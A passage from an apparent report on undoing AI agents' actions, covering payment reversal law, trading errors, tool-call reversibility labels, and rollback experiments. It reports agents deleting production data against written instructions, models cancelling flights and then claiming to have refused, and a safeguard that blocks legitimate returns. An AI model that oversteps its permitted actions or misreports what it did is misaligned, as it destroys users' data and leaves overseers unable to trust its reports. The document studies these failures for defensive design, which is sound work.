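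An agent that can pay a bill by wire or by card should normally use the card, even if it costs slightly more, because the buyer can take back a card payment months later. The seller may prefer a wire for the same reason. The 60-day right belongs to consumers, so a company should check what its contract says before relying on a business card.

### Knight Capital and the stock exchanges

Stock exchanges give traders far less time, because others buy and sell in response to each trade within seconds. US exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, one with an obvious error in its price, size or other terms. After the flash crash of May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, the exchanges replaced much of their officials' discretion with fixed thresholds. If an incident affected 20 or more stocks, they would cancel only trades priced at least 30 percent away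 from a reference price. A firm that wanted a review generally had to ask within 30 minutes of the trade.

These rules applied to Knight Capital, an American trading firm, after a software failure on August 1, 2012. Its technicians had installed new software on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders set off an old program that kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved far enough to qualify. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars and survived only because outside investors rescued it.

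Knight had undoubtedly made a mistake, but most of its trades took place at fairly ordinary prices. The people on the other side had no reason to suspect an error, and many had probably bought or sold something else because of those trades. Cancelling them would have moved part of Knight's loss to these people. The thresholds protect them by leaving the firm that made the error with almost no power to undo its trades.

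The firm's staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which started the old program on those servers too.

Trades like these would be even harder to cancel if an agent made them today. Since 2013, US exchanges have used price bands that block trades too far from recent prices, and they have since limited when they will review trades made inside the bands during normal hours. These rules prevent the most extreme errors, but a firm that makes many mistaken trades at believable prices has to bear the cost.

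### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

When Citibank sent money by mistake in August 2020, getting it back depended partly on whether the recipients were willing to return it. The bank handled loan payments for Revlon, a cosmetics company, and meant to send Revlon's lenders about 7.8 million dollars in interest. It also sent nearly 900 million dollars of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. Three people had approved the payment after misunderstanding which boxes to tick in the bank's software.

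Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. These lenders knew about the mistake and could have reversed the payment. But Revlon was in financial trouble and its debt was trading at a steep discount, so returning the money would have meant giving up far more than they could expect to get by selling their loans.

Citibank sued and lost in February 2021. The trial judge applied a New York rule that lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor did not know about the mistake when the money arrived. In September 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed the ruling. It held that the rule didn't apply because Revlon's loan was not due until 2023, and that the surprising payment should have led the lenders to ask questions. Winning took Citibank two years, and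 a smaller company might not have survived the wait.

The result might well have been different if the loan had already been due. Whether a payment can be reversed can therefore depend on the terms of someone else's debt, which an agent can't determine if it sees only an amount and an account number.

### Legal powers to reverse an automated decision

Some laws give people a right to undo what happened in a dealing with a machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, is in force in every US state except New York. Section 10 covers a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", a broad term for software that acts without a person reviewing each step. The person may avoid the effect of the error if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the person must also:

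- promptly tell the other party about the error and that they did not intend to be bound;
- take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or destroy it if told to;
- not have used it or benefited from it.

Suppose a guest types 11 rooms instead of 1, and the hotel's booking agent accepts the order immediately. The guest can escape the contract by promptly telling the hotel about the error. If the agent had first shown a summary and asked the guest to confirm it, the guest would probably lose this right and have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The section gives companies a reason to offer customers a chance to correct errors.

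This part of section 10 gives much less help to the people who deploy agents. If the hotel's agent offers a room for 10 dollars instead of 100, the hotel isn't protected, because the provision covers only individuals. A traveller whose own AI assistant books the wrong week may not be protected either, because the law speaks of an error "made by the individual". A court might treat the assistant's error as the traveller's, but the drafters in 1999 were thinking of people pressing wrong keys. Another provision of section 10 applies when both sides agreed to a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it. That side may be able to avoid the effect of the error if the other would have caught it by following the procedure too. Companies whose agents trade with each other could usefully agree on such a procedure in advance.

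*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, requires developers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee them "disregard, override or reverse" the output. These people must also be able to stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

This provision doesn't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to delay it, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management, so developers still lack an agreed standard for what counts as an adequate power to reverse.

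Article 14 also covers less than its wording might suggest. It applies only to high-risk systems, and many everyday agents, including one that manages hotel bookings, are unlikely to count as high-risk. Reversing a system's output is also easier than reversing its effects. If a recruitment system rejects a qualified applicant, a manager can change the rejection to an acceptance, but the company may have already given the job to somebody else. Article 14 gives the manager no power over that person's contract, and it would not oblige a bank to return a payment. It can ensure that the operator can reverse a decision within the system, but the operator still needs the agreement of others or a separate legal right to reverse effects outside it.

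### Whether the agent should hold the power to undo

An agent that can reverse its own actions can usually do so faster than anyone else, because it is already connected to the system, may still have the old value, and doesn't need to wake anyone up. Removing this ability entirely would turn many small mistakes into requests for help.

The access an agent needs to make a repair may also let it do more damage. A token that can restore any volume can often delete any volume, and PocketOS's agent used this kind of broad access. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports a similar loss, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

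An agent may also be the wrong party to judge what needs repairing. Abdelwahab observes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make matters worse. He works for a company with an interest in blaming the agent, but the file-deletion reports that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest the same. People also make matters worse this way, as Knight's staff did, but an agent can repeat a bad repair hundreds of times before anyone looks.

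Whether an agent's mistake can be undone matters most, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a database outage costs a company 1,000 dollars an hour and a person would take six hours to respond, so waiting costs 6,000 dollars. An agent could restore the database almost at once, but there is a 2 percent chance that it would destroy the only backup, a loss of 500,000 dollars. The expected cost of letting it try is 0.02 × 500,000 = 10,000 dollars, so the company should wait. Now suppose the agent can read the backup but cannot alter it. If it fails, the company just waits for the person, so the expected cost is 0.02 × 6,000 = 120 dollars, and the company should let the agent try.

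The agent can therefore have the power to restore if it has no power over the copies. In practice, an operator could set these limits:

- The agent may reverse its own recent changes, using copies it can read but cannot edit or delete.
- It cannot shorten the time for which the system keeps copies, or cancel a scheduled backup.
- It restores into a new location where possible, so that a bad restore doesn't overwrite the present state.
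- After one or two failed attempts, the harness stops it and calls a person.

The software that holds the data must enforce the limits on agents. PocketOS's agent was working under written instructions not to run destructive commands, and Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice. Railway now offers agents a connection with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that work only in the workspaces and projects the user selects. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong volume in one of those projects, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

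People should handle some reversals even when an agent could. Refunds are easy to automate, but an agent that issues one whenever it suspects an error can give away a lot of money, and recovering it would require the customers' cooperation. The operator can cap the amount refunded. If an agent detects that it has emailed the wrong person, it should report this immediately and leave the apology to someone who can judge what the recipient has learned.

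### Who can act at the hotel

The hotel manager discovers the four mistakes at nine in the morning. If the agent deleted the volume at three the previous afternoon and the cloud provider waits 48 hours before erasing it permanently, as Railway does, 18 hours have passed and 30 remain to restore it. The provider probably emailed a warning, but the agent handles the hotel's email, so it's possible that no person has seen it. The manager should find out who has an administrator's login, in case the agent's account is the only administrator account.

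That call to the provider should come early. If the provider has no delay, its engineers may still hold a copy that they will soon overwrite. The booking is also urgent, since another guest could take the original room, and correcting the email helps most before the guest buys a ticket. The charge can be reversed for the longest time, but leaving it would be unkind, and the guest might also ask the bank for the money. If both the hotel and the bank return the 400 dollars, US rules let the bank withdraw its credit, provided the guest doesn't end up out of pocket.

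| Action | Who can reverse it | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the booking | The hotel, with the guest's agreement if the guest has accepted the change | Until someone else takes the original room, and at the latest until the stay begins |
| Charges the card 400 dollars | The hotel, by a refund | As long as the payment provider allows refunds of that charge |
| | The guest's bank, if the guest disputes a credit card charge | 60 days after the first statement that shows it, and possibly longer under the card network's rules |
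| Emails the guest | Nobody, once the guest has read it, though the hotel can send a correction | A correction helps most before the guest acts on the email |
| Deletes the storage volume | An administrator at the hotel, if the provider delays deletions | 48 hours after the deletion, under a policy like Railway's |
| | The provider's engineers, if they hold another copy and agree to help | Until they delete or overwrite that copy, a date the hotel has to ask for |

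## Labelling real tool calls

The hotel manager had a whole morning to find out what could be undone and by whom. A harness has to decide at once whether to run a tool call, so it needs either a class that someone has already assigned or a quick way to work one out. There are four main methods:

| Method | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-made record for each tool | Someone who knows the tool, its arguments and the company's backups | Nobody has written the record, or the tool has changed since |
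| Hints from the tool's maker | A maker who is honest and careful | The hints are missing or wrong, or have no term for the effect |
| An automatic search for a reverse sequence | A hand-made list of which tools undo which | It blocks legitimate work when it finds no way back |
| A language model's judgement | A description of the call and its circumstances | The model overlooks consequences that it could have worked out |

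### Hand-made records

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft a registry of 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. Each tool's record gives its class, the reason for that class and a link to evidence. It can also describe how to compensate for the action and how long it can be undone.

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
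| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

The share of tools in R4 is far above the 0.8 percent of tool calls that Anthropic estimated to be irreversible, but the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and classifies it by the worst it can do.

A record starts with a base class, which reflects the tool's broadest effect. Rules then give a different class, usually a lower one, to calls whose arguments match a pattern. The software tries the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If none matches, the call keeps the base class.

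Safe rules are hard to write. Suppose a rule lowers the class of any deletion whose path begins with "/scratch/", a folder for temporary files. The path "/scratch/../bookings" fits the rule, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the call deletes the bookings. Similarly, a database query that begins with SELECT normally just fetches data, but it can also run a stored function that may change or delete records. For example, "SELECT cancel_unpaid_bookings()" could cancel half a hotel's bookings. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend rules that match a narrow form known to be harmless, and advise against rules that only check for the absence of dangerous words.

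They ran 738 checks on their rules, and the software returned the expected class every time. But they had derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show that the software applies the rules correctly, not that the rules are right.

A tool with no record counts as irreversible unless it has hints from a trusted maker. This default is a nuisance when a company connects a new service, because the harness will show a confirmation prompt for every call until someone writes the records.

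The registry's accuracy is unclear because nobody has established the right answers. In Sufi's review, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels, 67 were higher and 6 were lower, but that 51 percent agreement doesn't measure accuracy. The AI model that proposed most of the ratings also made mistakes. For example, it suggested "no effect" for a browser tool after overlooking an option that saves the output to a file.

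The sample also affected the match rate, because it included every tool in R1 and R2, which make up only 9 percent of the registry and had some of the lowest match rates. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would give a match rate of about 74 percent. The direction of the mismatches is more useful to an overseer than the rate. When Sufi's label differed from the draft, it was nearly always more cautious, so a company that adopts the registry should expect to raise some of its labels.

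Nobody could write records by hand for every tool. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a count of 177,436 published tools, of which 536 is 0.3 percent. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found 24,135 servers in the protocol's official registry in August 2026, up from 16,548 less than six weeks earlier. But a company needs records only for the tools its own agents can call, perhaps a few dozen. Keeping those records current will probably be harder than writing them, because a tool's maker can add an argument without telling anyone who relies on the record.

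### Hints from the tool's maker

MCP lets the maker of a tool attach four yes-or-no hints to it. If the maker leaves one out, a default applies.

| Hint | Question | Default | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the approval prompt |
| Destructive | If the tool changes things, can it do more than add to them? | Yes | Show a warning first |
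| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Does the tool deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes | Check the result for untrustworthy content |

The defaults are cautious. A tool without hints counts as one that can destroy things, reaches outsiders and isn't safe to repeat.

The hints are only as reliable as the server's maker, because a server can mark a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard's official blog, recounts that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked during the design how anyone could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The designers compromised by requiring the software running the agent to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A company can therefore rely on hints from servers it runs itself, even though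 the same hints would be weak evidence from a stranger's server.

Even an honest toolmaker can't use the four hints to describe whether an action can be undone. The destructive hint comes closest, but the Model Context Protocol reference documentation contrasts destructive changes with purely additive ones. Posting a patient's diagnosis on a public page only adds information, so a toolmaker could fairly mark the tool as non-destructive even though the disclosure can't be undone. Moving a file to a recycle bin might count as destructive, although anyone can move it back.

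Waghmare and Sufi measured how much this matters by translating hints into classes. Read-only tools become R0. Of the rest, open-world tools become R4, destructive closed-world tools become R3, and other closed-world tools become R1. No combination of hints produces R2, because no hint covers refunds or cancellation fees.

The comparison was possible for 481 tools. The translated hints gave the same class as the registry for 363 of them, a higher class for 85 and a lower class for 33. The hints and the registry disagreed on all 13 compensable tools. Most of the matches were read-only tools. Of the 178 tools that the registry places in R1 or above, the hints gave the same class for 83, or 47 percent.

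If a person had to approve everything from R2 upwards, the hints and the registry would give different results for 61 tools. With the hints, the harness would require approval for 41 tools that the registry lets through, and would let through 20 that the registry holds back, including 14 in R4. The registry's labels are drafts, so the hints may be right in some of these cases.

Many tools have no hints. Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers, and 195 worked. Of the 2,766 tools they offered, 58.8 percent had none of the four hints. Makers labelled all their tools on 72 servers and none on 122. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, estimated that 70 percent of destructive tools on registry servers have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step of their own, with a plausible range of 43 to 88 percent.

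Missing hints would do little harm if agent software applied the cautious defaults, but it rarely does. Yao and colleagues traced an ordinary tool call through 41 open-source applications and toolkits for running agents, and found that a destructive hint made no difference in 39 of them. They also found that roughly 5 percent of the destructive tools they sampled carried hints marking them as read-only or non-destructive. Some of those tools' makers may have followed the protocol correctly, since the researchers counted sending a message as destructive, and it arguably isn't under the protocol's definition.

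### Searching for a way back

Software can look for a sequence of actions that would reverse the call, instead of looking up the call's class. The idea comes from classical planning, which calls an action reversible if such a sequence exists. *POLAR* summarises later planning research that distinguishes sequences guaranteed to reverse an action from those that only might. Researchers also study whether the same sequence works from every starting state. For example, switching a light off always reverses switching it on, but no fixed sequence reverses overwriting a file, because the reversal depends on the file's previous contents.

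A planner needs a complete description of what every action does. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, have instead tried to learn from experience which actions can be reversed. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained a second behaviour that returns the agent to its starting point, and stopped the agent when the return seemed unlikely to succeed. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a model to guess which of two observations came first. When the order is easy to guess, as with an intact vase and a broken one, the change probably can't be reversed. These methods need many trials in a setting where breaking things does little harm, and a hotel can't let its agent delete storage volumes for practice.

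*POLAR* describes a search designed for agents that call tools. A person, the curator, first lists how the tools in a given field reverse one another. Before each call that would change something, the software checks the current state of the database and uses the list to assemble a reverse sequence. Each step in the sequence gets a score according to its tier:

| Tier | Relation | Score of the step |
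|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses the action | *w* |
| T2 | The tool can reverse its own action while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for the action at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an outside effect, such as sending an email | 0 |

Here *w* is the curator's confidence in the entry, and both *w* and the loss lie between 0 and 1. The whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step *u*:

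φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π.

If the software finds no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it blocks the call.

Suppose an airline's agent is about to add a bag to a reservation and move the passenger to a later flight. The same tool can remove the bag while the reservation exists, and the curator's confidence in that entry is 0.99, so the step scores 0.99. Moving the passenger back would cost a fare difference, which counts as a loss of 0.10. With a confidence of 0.95, that step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. The sequence gets the lower of the two scores, 0.855, and passes. If the sequence also includes emailing the passenger a voucher, that step scores 0, and so does the whole sequence.

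Scoring a sequence by its weakest step doesn't account for accumulated losses, so twenty fare differences score the same as one. The software adds up losses only to choose among sequences that have already passed. The score also mixes loss with uncertainty. A score of 0.85 can mean a certain loss of 15 percent, which calls for a budget, or no loss but some doubt about whether the reversal exists, which calls for a test.

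The experiments used six models on simulated customer-service tasks in three domains, with 150 attempted runs for each model-domain pair. Task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of the 18 pairs.

| Domain | Models whose reward rose | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.029 | 0.242 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.053 | 0.060 |

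The four weaker models gained on the airline tasks. For the two strongest models, reward fell in five of six pairs. In retail, the software most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers legitimately ask for. Reward measures whether the agent completed the task correctly, so these results don't show how much harm the blocking prevented.

A further test casts doubt on whether the search itself produced the gains. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so when the search could use only T1 relations, the software blocked nearly every change. For one of the weaker models, reward rose by 0.087 under this restriction, compared with 0.080 when the search could use T1 to T3. Blocking nearly every change apparently helped this model as much as searching did, perhaps because many of its changes were wrong.

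The method also saves less work than "automatic" suggests, because the curator must still describe every tool that can change something. If the curator lists an inverse for a tool but forgets to mention that the tool sends an email, the software will approve the call. The software also doesn't test the reverse sequence before relying on it, and Waghmare and Sufi found in their recovery experiments that even a documented undo command could leave something behind. The search does add a specific reverse sequence to the record, which someone can inspect and test.

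### Asking a language model

A language model can judge a tool that nobody has described before, so it is the easiest method to start with. In one comparison in the *POLAR* experiments, a second language model, the critic, reviewed each proposed change. Reward rose in 9 of the 18 pairs, one more than with the search.

There is little direct evidence on how well models classify reversibility. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related ability, knowing when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a failed tool, so that the model should act in one but not the other. A model scores only if it gets both right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

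The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right. On average, the models completed 81 percent of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59 percent of those they should have refused. Newer models have since come out and may do better. The models held back no more often when more was at stake. When they should have refused, they did so in 63 percent of responses to tasks that involved changing something and 62 percent of responses to tasks that only required a report.

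In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent, the agent took a critical action and then claimed to have refused. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about a tenth of their runs on tasks that involved changes. Someone who read only the final message would think that nothing had happened. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Where the reason for stopping emerged only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had already returned that information.

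These tests measured restraint in the middle of a task. A model may well answer correctly when asked directly whether a cancellation can be undone, but still cancel the flight during a task. This is a reason to have a separate model judge whether a call can be undone before it is made, and to check what happened in the harness's log rather than in the agent's message.

Reading can have consequences too, and models often miss them. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested this with 60 short stories in which the agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Under one rule, reading only gives the agent information, while under the other, whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading can close off an option. In one story, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head that usually gets left behind. The agent can go back and load it onto the van, or first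 look at a photo of the hall taken after the van left. Under the second rule, if the photo shows the head still there, the agent can no longer load it, and the dance can't happen. The head gets onto the van unaided only 3 times in 10, so choosing to look cuts the chance of success from 100 percent to 30.

Half of the stories contained a record that the agent would do better to leave unread. Five models read these trap records at very different rates:

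| Model | Runs in which it read the trap record |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% |

The two Claude models and GPT-6 Luna applied the rule only after reading a trap record, when they almost always gave up the blocked change or attempted it while expecting it to fail. Adding one sentence saying that reading can make some changes impossible cut their trap reads by a third to a half. When Zhang put the same reminder under every record, their trap-read rates fell to between 1 and 6 percent. The reminders did not help GPT-4o-mini.

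Reads can also use something up outside the artificial setting of time travel. Opening a message may send a read receipt, and some download links work only once. Labels of "no effect" are worth checking for such cases, especially because overseers have least reason to question them. Zhang suggests that warnings may work better in each tool's description than in the agent's general instructions. That is untested, and another benchmark, CAREFUL-Bench, found no measurable benefit from describing effects in tool documentation.

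### Labels for the hotel's tools

The hotel's agent uses few enough tools that the manager can write the records by hand. The other methods are useful as checks. A language model can draft the records for a person to approve. A hint from a maker the hotel doesn't know can justify raising a class, but not lowering one.

| Tool call | Class from accurate hints | Base class in the record | Rule that lowers the class |
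|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the booking | R3 | R3, because another guest may take the old room | R2 if the harness has saved the old entry and the system is holding the old room |
| Charges the card 400 dollars | R4 | R3, because staff may have to sort out an unusual charge | R2 if the card belongs to the guest on the booking, the amount is under 500 dollars and the agent can refund it |
| Emails the guest | R4 | R4 | None, because an email discloses something |
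| Deletes the storage volume | R3 or R4, depending on whether the maker treats the cloud account as open-world | R4 | R1 if the harness has confirmed a complete copy that the agent can restore from but not delete; otherwise R3 if an administrator can cancel the deletion within 48 hours |

The hints alone don't distinguish a charge the agent could refund from an email nobody can recall. The rules do, but two of them depend on facts that change from hour to hour, such as whether the old room is still on hold, so the harness has to check those facts when the agent makes the call. On the afternoon in question, nobody had confirmed that a copy of the volume existed or asked how long the provider delays deletions, so the deletion should have carried the label R4.

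## Handling partial and costly rollback

A reversibility label describes what someone could undo at the moment the agent acts. By the time anyone tries to undo the action, a colleague may have edited the same file or a customer may have read the message. Reversals go wrong in five main ways, and an overseer can check for each before starting a reversal.

| Problem | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
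| Residue stays behind | Run the action and its reversal on a copy, then list every difference | Repair the difference, or ask those affected to accept it |
| The rollback would erase later work | Compare the present state with the state the agent left | Reverse only the agent's change, or stop and ask |
| Other actions have built on the mistake | Search the logs for anything that used the changed value afterwards | Correct those actions as well |
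| Someone has seen or acted on the result | Check what left the system, such as messages and downloads | Tell those people, and compensate them if they lost something |
| Recovery costs more than it saves | Compare the cost of the reversal with the harm it would remove | Leave the change in place and deal with the harm another way |

### Erasing a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi tested the danger to later work on small text files. Their scripts saved a copy of a file, edited it as an agent would and, in some trials, edited it again as a colleague would. They then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways:

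- Whole-file restoration writes the saved copy back, whatever has happened since.
- Guarded restoration writes it back only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did.
- A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the present file, and takes out only what the agent changed.

They ran every combination on four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings.

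| Colleague's later edit | Whole-file restoration | Guarded restoration | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored the file, 4 of 4 | Restored the file, 4 of 4 | Restored the file, 4 of 4 |
| In a separate paragraph | Erased the colleague's edit, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, 4 of 4 |
| On the same line | Erased the colleague's edit, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |

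When a method left the file alone, the agent's mistake stayed in it, so this doesn't count as recovery. But a person can still sort out the two edits without losing anything. In another scenario, the script could not save a copy beforehand, and the software withheld the agent's edit.

The same thing happens in databases. The researchers had an agent's tool create a table, let another writer add a row to it, and then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. In both trials, this also deleted the other writer's row. Anyone who checked only whether the database matched its starting state would have considered the recovery perfect. PocketOS faced a related problem when its deleted data was restored after customers had spent a weekend working from an older copy.

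Reversing an agent's change is safer if the update first checks that the change is still in place. If an agent has changed a price from 100 dollars to 80, the instruction "set the price to 100 if it is still 80" can't overwrite a colleague's later change to 90. Waghmare and Sufi tried this kind of conditional update on database rows. It restored the agent's row and kept the later edit when that edit was to another row, but changed nothing when the later edit was to the same row.

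Instructions such as "undo the last change" are unsafe for a similar reason. In Git, the usual way to undo a saved version is to step back one version from the latest. When the researchers did this after a second contributor had saved a version on top of the agent's, the command removed the contributor's version from the end of the history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file remained on disk. An undo command should specify the change it is meant to reverse, and stop if that change is no longer the latest.

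*Task-State Governance* gives a standard that covers all these cases. It describes a task by the state the user wants, the facts that must stay as they are, and the state that a fresh look at the software reveals. The task has succeeded only if

*S*(observed) ⊨ *S*(desired) and *S*(observed) ⊨ *S*(preserve),

where ⊨ means "satisfies". For a rollback, the desired state is the old value of whatever the agent changed, and the facts to preserve include everything that other people have changed since. Deleting the database table met the first condition and failed the second.

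The paper's prototype, TaskVM, marks other people's edits as conflicts for the user to settle. Before a rollback, it also shows which steps it would restore and flags the effects it can't compensate for automatically. In a study with 37 participants, people felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM than with a chat interface. They watched replayed runs with identical outcomes, so the study measured their confidence rather than their success at recovery.

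### Residue that is easy to miss

TaskVM checks what appears on the screen, so it misses residue that never appears there. For example, while a user is combining two lines of work, Git keeps small marker files that record which version it is merging in. Waghmare and Sufi saved a new version during such a merge and then undid the save with the documented command. In each of two trials, the command restored the files, the selection of changes and the position in the history, but not the markers. The user's next save would then look like an ordinary one, with no link to the work it had combined. Someone might discover this only weeks later, when Git tried to merge the same changes again.

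The draft registry had labelled saving a version as restorable because of that undo command. The label is correct for ordinary saves, where the command worked in both trials, but it needs the condition "unless a merge is pending".

Staging files again doesn't always reverse the clearing of Git's staging area, which holds the changes selected for the next commit. It restored the earlier state when the user had staged a whole file. But if the user had staged one version of a file and then kept editing, staging the file again picked up the newer text, and the version they had chosen was no longer staged.

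How someone attempts a recovery can matter as much as what they are recovering. In the browser tests described earlier, text typed in a tab before it was closed sometimes came back, depending partly on how the user returned to the page. One page in the tests saved the user's first edit but not the final text.

| Route back | Page that saved nothing: Chromium and Firefox | Page that saved nothing: Safari | Page that saved only the first edit: Chromium and Firefox | Page that saved only the first edit: Safari |
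|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the address again | Nothing | Nothing | Earlier draft | Earlier draft |
| Reopen the closed tab | Full text | Nothing | Full text | Earlier draft |
| Restart the browser | Nothing | Not tested | Earlier draft | Not tested |

An agent that has closed the wrong tab in Chromium can therefore recover the text by reopening the tab, but restarting the browser loses it. Getting back an earlier draft may be the worst result in the table. An empty box is obviously a loss, but a user may send a plausible draft without noticing that the last paragraph is missing.

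These experiments are small. The Git and database tests used six tools in 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts, and the browser tests covered 46 cases in Chromium, 46 in Firefox and 20 in Safari. The researchers repeated both sets and got the same results. Because software like this does the same thing every time, "4 of 4" is closer to one result seen four times than to four independent successes. The writers took turns, so the tests did not cover what happens when a colleague is typing during the rollback. The tests involved no outsiders, and the researchers chose cases that seemed likely to cause trouble.

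The tests therefore can't show how often rollbacks fail, but one exception is enough to show that a promise is too broad. Whether a restoration counts as exact also depends on what someone compares. Waghmare and Sufi left Git's internal log of movements out of their comparison because it changes with every undo.

### When people have already built on the mistake

A three-way merge compares text without regard to its meaning. Suppose an agent wrongly changes a room price in a brochure from 100 dollars to 80, and a colleague then writes in another paragraph that three nights cost 240. The merge would restore the price to 100 and keep the colleague's paragraph, which is now wrong. Finding such errors requires a record of who used the changed value.

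Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail server that keeps such a record. They wanted to help the people who run servers recover from their own mistakes, which earlier studies blamed for roughly 20 to 50 percent of outages. Recovery has three steps:

1. *Rewind.* The operator returns all of the server's stored data and software to a point before the problem began.
2. *Repair.* The operator fixes the cause, and may change anything, including the mail software itself.
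3. *Replay.* The system repeats everything the users have asked for since that point, this time on the repaired server.

Suppose an operator installs a spam filter on Monday that throws away genuine mail, and notices the mistake on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's backup would lose two days of messages and filing. The operator can instead rewind to Monday, correct the filter and replay the two days, which delivers the discarded messages and preserves the users' filing.

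Replay depends on recording requests rather than their results. A program in front of the server logs each delivery, deletion or move before the server handles it. If the log held only what the server had done, replaying it would again discard any messages the server had discarded. The log also keeps the order of requests where order matters, such as a request to create a folder followed by one to file a message in it.

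People may have read messages that the repair changes or removes. While the server runs normally, the system keeps a fingerprint of most of what it shows each user, and during replay it compares the new results with the old. If a message that someone has seen is now missing or different, the system puts a note of explanation and apology in that person's mailbox. It ignores differences that nobody saw and lets new messages appear without comment, because most differences are benefits of the repair.

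Some users will also have acted on what they read. A user might delete a message because a fault made it arrive blank. When the message arrives complete during replay, that reason no longer applies. The system can't determine why the user deleted the message, so as a precaution it cancels the deletion, notifies the user and lets them decide whether to delete it again. Similarly, if a colleague made decisions that relied on an agent's mistake, the agent's operator could ask the colleague to confirm any that would destroy something.

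Brown and Patterson also give operators time to catch errors before outsiders react. When the server rejects incoming mail, the sender immediately gets a notice that delivery has failed and that the server will keep trying. The server typically waits four hours before making the rejection final. If a faulty setting caused the rejection and the operator fixes it within that time, the message goes through. Once the rejection is final, replay does not deliver the message, since the sender may have sent it another way or telephoned instead.

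The system can explain changes only to its own users, and does not try to unsend mail that has left for other servers.

Recovery took time even on a small test system. With 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took nearly ten minutes, and replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic at its daily peak. At that rate, replaying a full day of peak traffic would take about 18 hours, though a real day would take less because traffic falls at night. During recovery, the server holds new mail, and users can read their messages but not change them. This interruption lasts longer if the mistake goes unnoticed for longer. The researchers blamed much of the delay on opening a new connection for every request, which better software could avoid. A later study by Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) tested the tool with human participants and found that it made the service more dependable, but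 that parts of its behaviour needed improvement.

Copying this design for agents would be harder. The e-mail server needed only 13 kinds of request, and its designers could work out which ones depended on others, but an agent may use dozens of tools from different makers. Replay would also repeat outside effects such as payments, unless the requests carried idempotency keys.

### A database that came back in part

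On July 28, 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's website, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool for managing structural changes. Prisma replayed the history of past changes in a disposable copy called a shadow database. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

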